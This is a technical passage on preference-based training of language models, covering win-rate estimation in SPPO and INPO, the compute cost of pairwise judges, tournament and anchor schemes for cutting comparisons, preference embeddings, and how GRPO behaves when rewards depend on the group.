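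Training on differences also avoids the normalizing term. *REBEL* (2024) fits the difference between two responses' win rates, so log Z cancels, much as the prompt-only term cancels in DPO. In the version for general preferences, two comparisons can be enough for each training example, one for each response against a shared third response. Wu and colleagues object that a loss based on differences can widen the gap between winner and loser without making the winner more probable. SPPO gives each response its own target to prevent this, so it needs some value for log Z.

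### How precise must the win rate be?

The theory gives little guidance on choosing K. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes exact win rates. For a finite sample, the result holds only informally, as K becomes very large.

Ordinary statistics shows how much accuracy more opponents would bring. If a response's win probability varies from one opponent to another with standard deviation s, the standard error of its average over K − 1 opponents is

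s / √(K − 1)

Response 1 in the worked example has win probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 against its four opponents. Their standard deviation is about 0.21, so the average of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.10. With 16 responses instead of five, the standard error would fall to about 0.05, but the number of comparisons would rise from 10 to 120. In general, halving the standard error takes four times as many opponents and about sixteen times as many comparisons.

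The estimate is even noisier when the judge only picks a winner instead of giving a probability. If two players are evenly matched, each verdict is like a coin toss, so the standard error with K responses is 0.5/√(K − 1), or 0.25 with five responses. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 opponents, and comparing all 101 responses with one another would take 5,050 comparisons for a single prompt.

With K = 5, each response's win rate is a rough estimate. Responses 1 and 2 do equally well against the three opponents they have in common, averaging 0.67 each. Response 1 ranks higher only because it wins their direct comparison 60% of the time. A different set of five samples could easily have reversed the order.

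Rough estimates may still be good enough, because the policy learns from many prompts. SPPO trains on about 20,000 per round, and a least-squares fit to noisy targets tends towards their average. If the estimate is too high for one prompt and too low for a similar one, the errors partly cancel.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyses how to rank chatbots by their average usefulness to people with different tastes when each person makes only a few repeated comparisons. With the simplest algorithm, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between two chatbots' average scores. This is because the algorithm makes a systematic error in estimating each person's preferences, which adding more people does not remove. Two versions that correct this error need only about log(1/Δ)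 comparisons per person. The setting is different from self-play training, but the result supports collecting a few comparisons in each of many contexts, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction.

Some of SPPO's errors are systematic. It picks the responses with the highest and lowest estimated win rates as winner and loser, which favours winners that happened to face weak opponents and losers that happened to face strong ones. The winner's target therefore tends to be too high and the loser's too low. Training on all K responses, which Wu and colleagues describe as the straightforward option, would avoid this bias.

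The preference model also makes systematic mistakes, which additional opponents don't correct. *S-SPPO* reports that PairRM often gives one response a very high chance of beating another that means almost the same thing. SPPO then pushes the two responses' probabilities apart even though the responses barely differ. *S-SPPO* proposes multiplying each target by 1 − S, where S measures the similarity in meaning between the winner and the loser. If responses 1 and 4 had a similarity of 0.9, their targets would shrink from ±0.12 to ±0.012.

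*S-SPPO* reports better results than SPPO with the same preference model and number of responses. Its loss also has a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart, so the corrected targets may not account for all of the gain. But the result suggests that at K = 5 the quality of the comparisons limits training at least as much as their number does.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested how the number of responses in the estimate affects performance, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.53% when they averaged over all five responses and 28.26% when they used only the winner and the loser. The benchmark has 805 prompts, and if each were a simple win or loss, a score of 28% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference of 0.27 points is therefore far too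 small to distinguish from chance.

The two-response estimate can change the targets considerably. In the worked example, response 1 beats response 4 with probability 0.9. Averaging that with 0.5, for response 1's tie against itself, gives response 1 a win rate of 0.70 and response 4 a win rate of 0.30. The targets become ±0.20 instead of ±0.12. If differences of this size barely affect the trained model, SPPO does not need precise win rates.

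However, both versions in the experiment used the same number of comparisons. In each, the policy generated five responses and PairRM compared them all to choose the winner and the loser. The versions differed only in how many of the resulting probabilities went into the targets. The experiment therefore does not show whether SPPO would do as well if it also chose its winner and loser from fewer comparisons.

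## What does one comparison cost?

One comparison can take several hundred times as much compute as another, so the choice of preference model or judge can affect total compute more than the number of comparisons per prompt. PairRM, at the low end, has 0.4 billion parameters and outputs its preference after one forward pass over both responses. A preference model with 8 billion parameters works similarly but is twenty times the size. A large judge model also processes instructions and generates reasoning before its verdict.

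The table shows the estimated compute for one call, at two operations per parameter for every token read or written. The estimates assume a 100-token prompt, 400-token responses, 300 tokens of instructions, 500 tokens of reasoning and a judge with 70 billion parameters. For comparison, an 8B policy needs about 8 trillion operations to write one such response.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) |
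|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 8B, one response | 500 | 0 | 8 |
| PairRM, 0.4B | 900 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Preference model, 8B | 900 | 0 | 14 |
| Judge with reasoning, 70B | 1,200 | 500 | 238 |

On these assumptions, one comparison by the judge takes more computation than the 240 PairRM comparisons needed to compare every pair of 16 responses in both orders.

SPPO's many comparisons add little computation only because PairRM, the model that makes them, is so small. With five responses per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 20 calls. For an 8B policy, writing the responses and training on two of them, as SPPO does, takes about 104 trillion operations. PairRM's 20 calls add 14 trillion, or 12% of the new total. An 8B scalar reward model would use about three times as many operations as PairRM to score the five responses. With the 8B preference model, the comparisons take 288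 trillion operations, or 73% of the total, and with the 70B judge they take 4,760 trillion, or 98%.

### Two responses, in both orders

Reading two responses together adds little compute in itself. The 8B preference model reads 900 tokens per pair, while a scalar reward model of the same size would read 1,000 to score the two responses separately, because it reads the prompt twice. The extra compute comes from rereading responses, since a pairwise model that compares five responses in both orders reads each one eight times.

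Some of this repetition is avoidable. Most language models process text from left to right, so a server can store the intermediate results for the prompt and the first response and reuse them for each opponent. In the example, this would reduce the tokens the 8B model processes per prompt from 18,000 to 10,100. The server can't reuse the results for the second response, because they depend on the first response.

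Running both orders helps correct for *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the input. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by giving three general vision-language models the same pairs of edited images in both orders. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL changed its choice on 25.5% of the pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 44.1%, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 54.7%. A judge choosing at random would change its choice on 50%. Judges of text may be more or less consistent than these models.

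A judge that changes its choice when the two responses are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so we can also calculate the accuracy of its consistent verdicts from the published accuracies. Consistent verdicts are right about 71% of the time for both the 8B and the 72B judge, but the 72B judge gives them on more pairs (75%, compared with 56%). The 8B judge needs about a seventh as much computation per consistent verdict.

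If a judge only names a winner and picks a different response when the order is swapped, averaging the two verdicts gives 0.5, which gives the policy no information about that pair. PairRM outputs a number, so the average of its outputs for the two orders can still favour one response.

Judging each pair in only one order, chosen at random, would avoid a second judgment. Position bias would average out over many prompts, but the verdict would be random on every pair where the judge's choice depends on the order. With Bai and colleagues' three judges, order alone would produce wrong verdicts on about 13% to 27% of pairs.

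It is uncertain how much such errors affect the trained policy, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained an image generator with GRPO, comparing the images for each prompt in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward. Training raised the model's score on their own benchmark from 61.3 to 69.5. When they reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the score still rose to 67.9, so most of the improvement remained. Position bias could do more harm than random reversals because it may favour the same kinds of error repeatedly, and the error rates above are higher than 10%.

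### Reasoning before the verdict

In the example, the 500 tokens of reasoning account for 29% of the judge's operations but probably most of its time. Ettinger and colleagues' measurements for Olmo 3 imply that generating a token took about 42 times as long as reading one. At that ratio, writing the reasoning would take as long as reading 21,000 tokens, or about 95% of the time per comparison. A server that handles many comparisons together would narrow the gap between generating and reading speed.

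Developers who use a commercial judge pay for these tokens directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lists prices per million tokens of $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, the reasoning for 20 comparisons would cost 15 cents per prompt with Gemini and 0.6 cents with GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, was much less reliable than Gemini in their small test, where models judged whether written critiques of responses were correct. Gemini matched the human label on 73% of 49 examples and GPT-4o-mini on 27%. But GPT-4o-mini also reached 73% when it extracted the main points of each critique and compared them with those in a critique written by a person. A good reference can therefore make up for a less reliable judge, though writing one for every comparison would cost far more than the cheaper model saves.

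Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained an 8B model to write a critique of a response and then score it. The model averaged 74.0% on two tests of agreement with known preferences, compared with 71.6% for a version that gave only the score. The critique thus improved agreement by 2.4 points, but required generating perhaps hundreds of tokens instead of a few.

Model size seems to matter more than reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that scalar reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69%, while 7B models that reason before choosing averaged 58% to 65%. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models reached 70% to 73%, about level with a 70B scalar model at 72%. The models also had different starting points and training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the results give little support for using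 extra compute to have a 7B model reason when an 8B scalar model is available.

At the larger sizes, the number of responses determines which model needs less computation. Under the table's assumptions, a 32B reasoning model needs 109 trillion operations to compare two responses, and a 70B scalar model needs 140 trillion to score both. For five responses, the scalar model needs 350 trillion, while the reasoning model needs about 1,090 trillion to compare every pair, even in only one order.

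The written reasoning is also a poor guide to whether a verdict is well founded. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with those of human annotators and judged the critique flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1, an open model trained to reason about pairs. With only two possible answers, a model can often guess correctly. They propose rewarding the judge for critiques that resemble human ones, which raised a 7B judge's average from 61.6% to 64.8%.

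### Why time grows more slowly than queries

Comparisons don't depend on one another, so a server can process many at once. Like batching response generation, this reduces the average time per comparison, and it spreads the fixed delays in each training step, such as sending requests, over more comparisons. Batching helps most with judges that write out their reasoning, because a judge that only reads its input can use a processor's full arithmetic capacity with far fewer comparisons. Once the hardware is fully occupied, total time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

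Wang, Li and colleagues measured the effect in 2025, using four H800 GPUs for training and four more to serve the reward model. The request counts match a setup with four prompts per step and each pair judged in only one order.

| Images per prompt | Scalar requests | Scalar time | Pairwise requests | Pairwise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

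With 8 images per prompt, switching from scalar scores to comparisons raised the reward time per step from 3 to 7 seconds. With 16 images, the switch raised the number of requests from 64 to 480, a factor of 7.5, and the time from 5 to 22 seconds.

The paper gives the increase in time as 3.1-fold, but an increase from 5 to 22 seconds is 4.4-fold, and rounding to whole seconds cannot explain the difference. A 3.1-fold increase does fit the rise from 7 to 22 seconds when the pairwise method goes from 8 images to 16, but requests then rise only 4.3-fold. Time grows more slowly than requests in both comparisons, though the gap is smaller than the two published figures suggest.

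The time for each pairwise step grows almost linearly with the number of requests, with about 2.4 seconds of fixed time plus 0.04 seconds per request. Most of the apparent drop in time per request therefore comes from spreading the fixed time over more requests. Once the fixed time is a small part of the total, doubling the number of comparisons would roughly double the time, unless the developer added processors.

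These timings cover only the reward computation, and the two methods used different reward models, so the timings don't isolate the effect of reading pairs. They also come from image generation. In language-model training, a judge that writes long critiques could take far more than 0.04 seconds per request on the same hardware.

Another way to save time is to judge finished responses while the policy is still generating others. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this when they trained a 7B judge and used GPT-5-mini to grade its critiques. Each step took 289 seconds when grading waited for generation to finish and 196 seconds when the two overlapped. A step with neither the grader nor the second model trained on its grades took 156 seconds. Overlapping reduces the delay, but the developer still pays for every query.

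### Pairwise judges in language-model training

Song and colleagues measured this more directly for text. They trained three reward models from the same 32B base on the same data, then used each to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The first was an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer. The second followed RM-R1 and wrote reasoning about pairs. The third was their own, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), which writes a critique and a score for one response at a time. Training each reward model took eight AMD MI300X GPUs, and each reinforcement-learning run took sixteen, half of them to serve the reward model. The last column is calculated from those numbers.

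| Reward model | Time to train it | Reinforcement learning | Reward time per step | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 h | 38 h | 133 s | 776 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 h | 108 h | 560 s | 2,208 |
| IRPM (one response) | 82 h | 47 h | 210 s | 1,408 |

Reinforcement learning took 2.8 times as long with the pairwise model as with the Bradley–Terry model. The differences between the runs suggest that each had about 600 steps, in which case running the pairwise model accounted for roughly 85% of the time in its run. A large enough judge can therefore replace generation as the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

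IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise model but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning. A developer who used the same reward model for several runs would train it only once. Each later run would take 24% longer with IRPM than with the Bradley–Terry model, and 184% longer with the pairwise model than with Bradley–Terry.

### Replacing comparisons with scores

IRPM learns from ordinary preference pairs, so it needs no human scores. For each pair, the model writes four critiques and scores of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, without seeing the two responses together. A score for the chosen response is rewarded if it exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and a score for the rejected response is rewarded if it falls far enough below the chosen response's average. GRPO then makes the rewarded critiques and scores more probable. Once trained,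 the model scores K responses in K calls.

Bai and colleagues train their Thinking Reward Model for images in a similar way, after teaching it to write a checklist for each image and score the image against it. Both teams found that rewarding ever larger gaps between the two scores pushed the scores to the extremes, so they give no extra reward once a score clears the margin.

How much accuracy does the replacement lose? With the same 32B base and 21,000 training pairs, Song and colleagues report these results:

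| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise with reasoning | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

IRPM scores only 0.6 points lower than the pairwise model on average, with a score 4.7 points lower on one benchmark and 3.5 points higher on the other. In a separate test with 8B models and equal numbers of training samples, the pairwise model scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher. J1, the strongest published pairwise model in the comparison, averaged 81.8% over four benchmarks, against 77.2% for IRPM.

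Averaging eight scores per response raised IRPM to 81.4%, partly because it reduced the share of pairs with tied scores from 8.2% to 0.5%. But with eight responses per prompt, that takes 64 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. Averaging two scores per response takes 16 calls, and IRPM reached 79.6% that way.

The trained policies show a similar trade-off. Song and colleagues trained a 7B policy on eight responses per prompt. Scoring those responses took 8 calls with IRPM and 32 with RRM, a pairwise model that they set to compare each response with four others. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with IRPM, a higher accuracy than with RRM. They report that IRPM beat RM-R1 only when they averaged four scores per response, which raised accuracy to 56.6% but took 32 calls, as many as RRM. MMLU-Pro questions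 have known answers, so the result may not carry over to tasks where quality is a matter of preference.

The evidence for images is mixed. On the image-generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Bai and colleagues' 9B scorer agreed with human preferences 67.9% of the time, more than any open model they tested, but that figure excludes pairs it scored equally. On image editing it reached 58.2%, below the two pairwise judges whose position bias they measured, an 8B model (62.0%) and a 72B model (65.8%). The scorer's final training stage, which used preference pairs, added 2.1 points in generation and 5.2 in editing.

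A developer can also keep an ordinary scalar reward model and calculate win rates from its scores, which requires no further calls. When Wang, Li and colleagues did this, their benchmark score rose from 63.6 to 64.3, and the images drifted less towards the dark style that the reward model scored highly. Real comparisons with a pairwise model raised the score to 69.5, but this was a different model, and the larger gain may simply be because it was more accurate.

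All of these replacements go back to using a scalar reward. IRPM can therefore provide much of a reasoning judge's accuracy with less compute, but it can't represent the intransitive preferences that the preference game was meant to handle.

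## How can the number of comparisons be reduced?

Most alternatives to comparing every pair of K responses need a number of comparisons that grows only in proportion to K. They either skip some pairs or work out the results without reading two responses together. The table shows the number of model calls per prompt when each pair is judged in one order.

| Method | Calls, K = 8 | Calls, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
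| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Knockout for the best and the worst | 11 | 23 |
| One anchor | 7 | 15 |
| One anchor, then a knockout | 14 | 30 |
| Preference embeddings (one response per call) | 8 | 16 |
| One query for the whole group | 1 | 1 |

A developer can also avoid estimating win rates altogether and train on a single verdict per prompt.

### One verdict instead of a win rate

SPPO estimates how often each response beats the current policy and trains towards that figure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove the estimate. Their method, INPO, samples two responses to a prompt, asks which is better, and uses only the answer. The policy it aims for in each round is

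πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) · μ(y | x)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

This is SPPO's update with an added pull towards the reference policy μ. The KL penalty's strength, β, sets the size of this pull, and when β = 0 the update reduces to SPPO's.

INPO works with gaps between responses, so the normalizing term cancels. Leaving out the prompt, let h measure how far training has moved the log-probability of y relative to that of y′, starting from a blend of the previous policy and the reference:

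h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − (1 − ηβ) log[πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)] − ηβ log[μ(y)/μ(y′)]

In the target policy, h(y, y′) equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates. Fitting h to that difference would require both win rates, so INPO fits it to a constant instead:

minimize E[(h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)²]

Here y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser of one comparison between two responses drawn at random from the current policy.

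The worked example with five responses helps explain why this is enough. Suppose the policy gives all five the same probability, and β is zero. Response 1 beats response 4 in 90% of comparisons, so the target for their gap is +η/2 in 90% of the labels and −η/2 in the other 10%. The average target is 0.4η. Similarly, the average targets for response 1's gaps with responses 2, 3 and 5 are 0.1η, 0.2η and −0.1η.

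No policy can satisfy all these requests, because it has only one log-probability for each response. The least-squares solution moves each response by the average of its requests. For response 1 that is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1)/5 = 0.12 times η, where the zero is for a comparison with itself. This matches the target of +0.12 that SPPO calculates from the full table. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove the general result that the loss with win rates and the loss with single verdicts differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so both have the same minimizer.

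The single verdict is much noisier, however, and the noise averages out only through training on many prompts. Ten comparisons can cover every pair among five responses to one prompt. Using them on ten prompts, with two responses each, requires 15 more responses. With the 8B policy and the 70B judge from the previous section, writing those 15 responses takes about 5% as much compute as the judging. With PairRM, writing them takes 120 trillion operations, while the ten comparisons take 7 trillion. INPO's loss therefore saves the most when each comparison requires a lot of compute, and it can use more compute than comparing all pairs when each comparison requires little.

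INPO also needs log-probabilities from two frozen models, the previous policy and the reference. The two are identical in the first round, but in later rounds the second model adds 4WL of compute per pair to DPO's 16WL.

### Finding the best and the worst by knockout

In their experiments, Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't use random pairs. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training uses only the best and the worst. When an 8B preference model does the judging, a knockout finds them:

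1. The eight responses form four pairs, and the model compares each pair (4 comparisons).
2. The four winners play two matches and then a final, which gives the best response (3 comparisons).
3. The four losers do the same, except that the loser of each match goes through, which gives the worst response (3 comparisons).
4. The model compares the best with the worst, and the pair enters the training data only if the best one wins (1 comparison).

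The total is 11 comparisons, versus 28 for all pairs. When K is a power of two, K responses require 3K/2 − 1 comparisons.

The proof no longer covers this procedure, because the average verdict equals the win rate only when the opponent is a random draw from the policy. In the worked example, random pairs would train the policy toward a gap of 0.24η between responses 1 and 4. Training only on that pair would make the target gap 0.4η, or 0.5η after step 4 had removed every case in which response 4 won. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose η by trying five values, which may correct the overall scale, but every pair now has the same target, however strong the preference was.

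In practice, INPO is therefore close to iterative DPO, which also trains on the best and worst responses in a group. INPO differs in that it uses a squared loss with a finite target instead of a logistic loss, and it measures change from a blend of two policies. It did better than iterative DPO and SPPO on the chat benchmarks that Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran, but its training pairs don't meet the conditions of the proof, so the proof doesn't explain these results.

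### When a knockout picks a different winner

If preferences are consistent and the judge makes no mistakes, a knockout tournament always finds the best response, whatever the draw. This guarantee no longer holds when preferences contain cycles. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and each entry gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C | D | Average against the others |
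|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.40 |

A has the highest average and D the lowest, but D usually beats A. Assume that the judge always names the likelier winner. There are three possible draws:

- If A meets D in the first round, A goes out. B beats C, then beats D in the final, and wins the knockout.
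- If A meets B, A goes through and beats C in the final.
- If A meets C, A goes through and beats B in the final.

A random draw therefore produces the wrong winner a third of the time.

The effect on INPO's training data is larger. In the first draw, A and C are compared for last place and C loses, so the policy learns to prefer B to C and never trains on A. In the other two draws, the knockout correctly finds that A is best and D is worst, but D beats A in the last comparison, so INPO discards the pair. If preferences were consistent, the best response would always win that comparison, so this step removes only prompts with a cycle or a judging error. The preference game was meant to handle some of these prompts better than a scalar reward does.

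Comparing all pairs doesn't find the equilibrium either, because the averages against the current policy determine only the next step. In this four-response game, the equilibrium gives D half of the probability, A a third and B a sixth, since D is the only response that beats A.

Better scheduling can't remove the problem entirely. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Dey that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to find the candidates that win the most pairwise contests grows with the square of the number of candidates. Far fewer are enough when the cycle at the top of the ranking involves only a few candidates. The linear methods therefore rely on real preferences being mostly consistent, or on cycles doing little damage.

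Knockouts are also sensitive to chance. If the judge's verdicts vary at random and a response has a 70% chance of winning each match, it wins all three rounds only 34% of the time. If each response were instead compared with all seven others, one unlucky verdict would matter much less.

### Comparing every response with one anchor

A simpler scheme picks one response as an *anchor* and compares the other K − 1 with it. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier method, Writing-Zero, does this for creative writing. Writing-Zero picks the anchor at random from the responses the policy has just written, so it needs no outside reference answer.

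Because the anchor is drawn at random from the policy, a response's average result against it over many draws equals the response's win rate. For any one prompt, though, all the responses face the same anchor, so their ranking depends on which one is drawn. In the four-response example, A ranks first when B or C is the anchor. When D is the anchor, A scores 0.4 and B and C score 0.7, so the best response ranks last of the three.

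Comparing responses with an anchor also loses detail. *ArenaRL*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), criticizes Writing-Zero for reducing each comparison to a positive or negative signal. If the anchor is the strongest response in the group, all the others get the same negative signal, so the policy learns nothing about which of them is better.

Jia and colleagues keep the anchor but use graded results. For each pair, their judge lists the main differences between the two responses, writes a set of weighted criteria that fit those differences, and gives each criterion a score from −2 to 2. The weighted average of these scores becomes the reward. This can separate a narrow win from a clear one, but the judge must write much more for each pair. With 16 responses, comparing all pairs would mean writing 120 sets of criteria, while comparing with the anchor alone takes 15.

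ArenaRL generates its anchor from the policy by *greedy decoding*, which means taking the most probable token at every step, and samples the other responses at temperature 0.8. A greedy response is likely to be of typical quality, so it is less often a poor choice of anchor than a random sample would be. But because it is not a random draw from the policy, a response's score against it measures success against one fixed style of answer, and repeating the comparison on more prompts doesn't turn that score into a win rate against the policy.

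### Seeding a tournament

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the anchor as the first stage of a tournament. They train agents for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, in which the policy reasons, calls search and navigation tools, and writes a plan. Each comparison is long because the judge, Qwen3-Max, reads both agents' reasoning and tool calls as well as their plans. The judge scores both agents, and the researchers run every pair in both orders and add up the scores.

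GRPO needs a reward for every response, but an unseeded knockout identifies the best response and ranks the rest poorly. With eight responses, consistent preferences and a random draw, there is a 43% chance that the second-best response loses to the best one before the final, including a 14% chance that it loses in the first round.

*Seeded single elimination* reduces these early meetings:

1. The judge compares the greedy anchor with each of the other K − 1 responses, and their scores give a provisional ranking.
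2. The highest seed plays the lowest, the second-highest plays the second-lowest, and so on. The bracket keeps the top two seeds apart until the final.
3. Winners advance until one response remains, which takes K − 1 matches.
4. Responses rank by how far they got. Those that went out in the same round rank by their average score over all their comparisons.

The two stages take 2K − 2 comparisons for K responses, or 14 for eight responses. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it runs 28 times, compared with 56 times if all pairs were compared this way.

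The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, which GRPO then standardizes. With eight responses, the top one always has an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. Ranking discards the size of the differences between responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO with ordinary scores magnifies the judge's noise when the responses in a group are nearly equal in quality. Their own rewards have a similar weakness, because eight nearly identical responses still receive the full range of advantages.

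Seeding doesn't solve the problem of cycles. If B were the anchor in the four-response example, the provisional order would be A, B, C, D. The bracket would then match A with D, the only opponent that usually beats it, and A would probably be eliminated in the first round.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same 8B model with five tournament formats and eight responses per prompt. The *Swiss system* pairs responses with the same record for three rounds and eliminates none. *Double elimination* uses a random draw and eliminates a response after two losses. A *round robin* compares all pairs. The last column shows how often two judge models preferred the trained agent's work to that of a strong commercial model, averaged over five kinds of travel task.

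| Format | Comparisons | Judge calls, both orders | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The model won 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning, so every format helped. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin. But the trained agents' win rates are only indirect evidence for this, because they don't measure how often each format ranked the responses correctly.

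The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 250 tasks, a win rate of about 30% has a standard error of nearly 3 points if each task is a simple win or loss. The 0.4-point difference between the seeded knockout and the round robin could easily be chance, and the 5.1-point difference between the anchor and the round robin is not conclusive. The results suggest that halving the number of comparisons did not greatly lower the win rate.

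A better argument for the seeded knockout is that it makes larger groups practical. With 16 responses per prompt, it takes 30 comparisons, only two more than a round robin among eight. The win rate rose to 41.8%, 8.9 points higher than with that round robin, though the policy had to generate twice as many responses.

Tournaments can reduce running time by less than they reduce the number of comparisons, because each round has to wait for the previous one. A seeded knockout with eight responses has four stages, while a round robin can send all its requests at once. Based on the *Pref-GRPO* timings, and assuming the fixed delay repeats at every stage, the knockout would take about 12 seconds per training step and the round robin about 7. With 16 responses, the knockout would be faster, taking about 17 seconds compared with 22. In both cases, the knockout would save money for a developer who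 pays for each query.

### Preference embeddings

A model can also fill in the whole table of win probabilities while reading each response only once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, whose general preference model learned cyclic preferences, does this by turning each response into a short list of numbers, called a *preference embedding*. A simple product of two embeddings then gives the probability that one response beats the other. In the smallest version, each response gets two numbers, a and b, and

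P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(a·b′ − b·a′)

If b is always 1, the expression in brackets becomes a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a as the reward. Letting b vary allows cycles. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. If the arrows for A, B and C have length 1 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°, the expression for A against B equals the sine of 120°, or 0.87, which gives A a 70% chance of winning. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, which almost exactly reproduces the 70% cycle that no scalar reward can represent.

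More complicated preference patterns require more numbers per response. Four numbers per response are enough to reproduce any table of win probabilities among five responses, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. It is harder to train a model to produce suitable numbers for responses outside its training data.

Comparing K responses takes K passes through the model, and the products used to compare them add almost no computation. With an 8B model, comparing five responses takes 40 trillion operations, the same as with a scalar reward model. A pairwise model of the same size needs 288 trillion to compare all the pairs in both orders. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the product, so the two probabilities always add up to one and position bias cannot arise.

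However, the model embeds each response without access to the other, so it may miss small differences that PairRM could detect. The method also requires a specially trained model. Asking a general judge which answer is better doesn't produce embeddings, so the method doesn't reduce the compute used by a large judge that reasons before its verdict.

### Ranking the whole group in one query

A general judge can instead read all K responses at once and rank them. Under the previous section's assumptions, ranking five responses in one call requires a 70B judge to read 2,400 tokens and write 500, which takes about 406 trillion operations. Judging all the pairs in both orders takes 4,760 trillion. Even if ranking five responses required five times as much reasoning, the single call would take 686 trillion.

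Agrawal and colleagues studied this approach for sorting search results, where a language model has to find the most relevant of 100 documents. Ranking k documents in one query gives the order of k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Their algorithm records these results and infers others from them. For example, if one query ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, it places A above C without another query. It stops once it has determined how each of the leading documents ranks against all the others.

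Across 14 data sets and five language models, this method nearly matched the quality of pairwise ranking while using a seventh of the tokens. The saving may not fully carry over to alignment, because documents and responses may differ in how hard they are to rank, and nobody trained a policy on the results.

When preferences form a cycle, we can't infer that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C. If the queries reveal a cycle, Agrawal and colleagues treat all its members as tied. This is reasonable for search results and for the symmetric 70% cycle, in which each answer is equally good. In the four-response example, however, A, B, C and D would all be tied, although their average win rates range from 0.40 to 0.67. A policy trained on those results would get no signal from the prompt.

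If one query covers the whole group, the judge returns a single ranking, so no cycle can appear. The order of the responses in the input is also harder to balance, because five responses can be arranged in 120 ways, compared with two ways for a pair.

### How GRPO treats rewards that depend on the group

Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the reward for a response in any method that ranks or compares responses within a group depends on which other responses the policy sampled. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence can change what GRPO optimizes.

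With an ordinary reward, subtracting the group's average doesn't change the average direction of GRPO's training, because a response has no influence on the rewards of the others. If it does influence them, the subtraction matters. Gao, Shi and colleagues study the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and prove that its expected update follows

(effect on the response's own reward) + α × (effect on the other responses' rewards), with α = −1/(K − 1)

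GRPO's α is negative, so it favours responses that lower the rewards of the others. Raising the group's total reward would require α = +1, and ignoring the other responses would require α = 0.

A diversity bonus is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the policy writes two responses, and each receives a quality score plus the same bonus for being different from the other. Both rewards and their average include the bonus, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, and the policy trains on quality alone, however large the bonus is. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight with four responses and three sevenths with eight, and the share stays below one half however many responses there are.

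Gao and colleagues trained a 9B model to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO drove the model towards the most common answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. With eight samples, the error was still 0.18. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the error to 0.08 with both two and eight samples.

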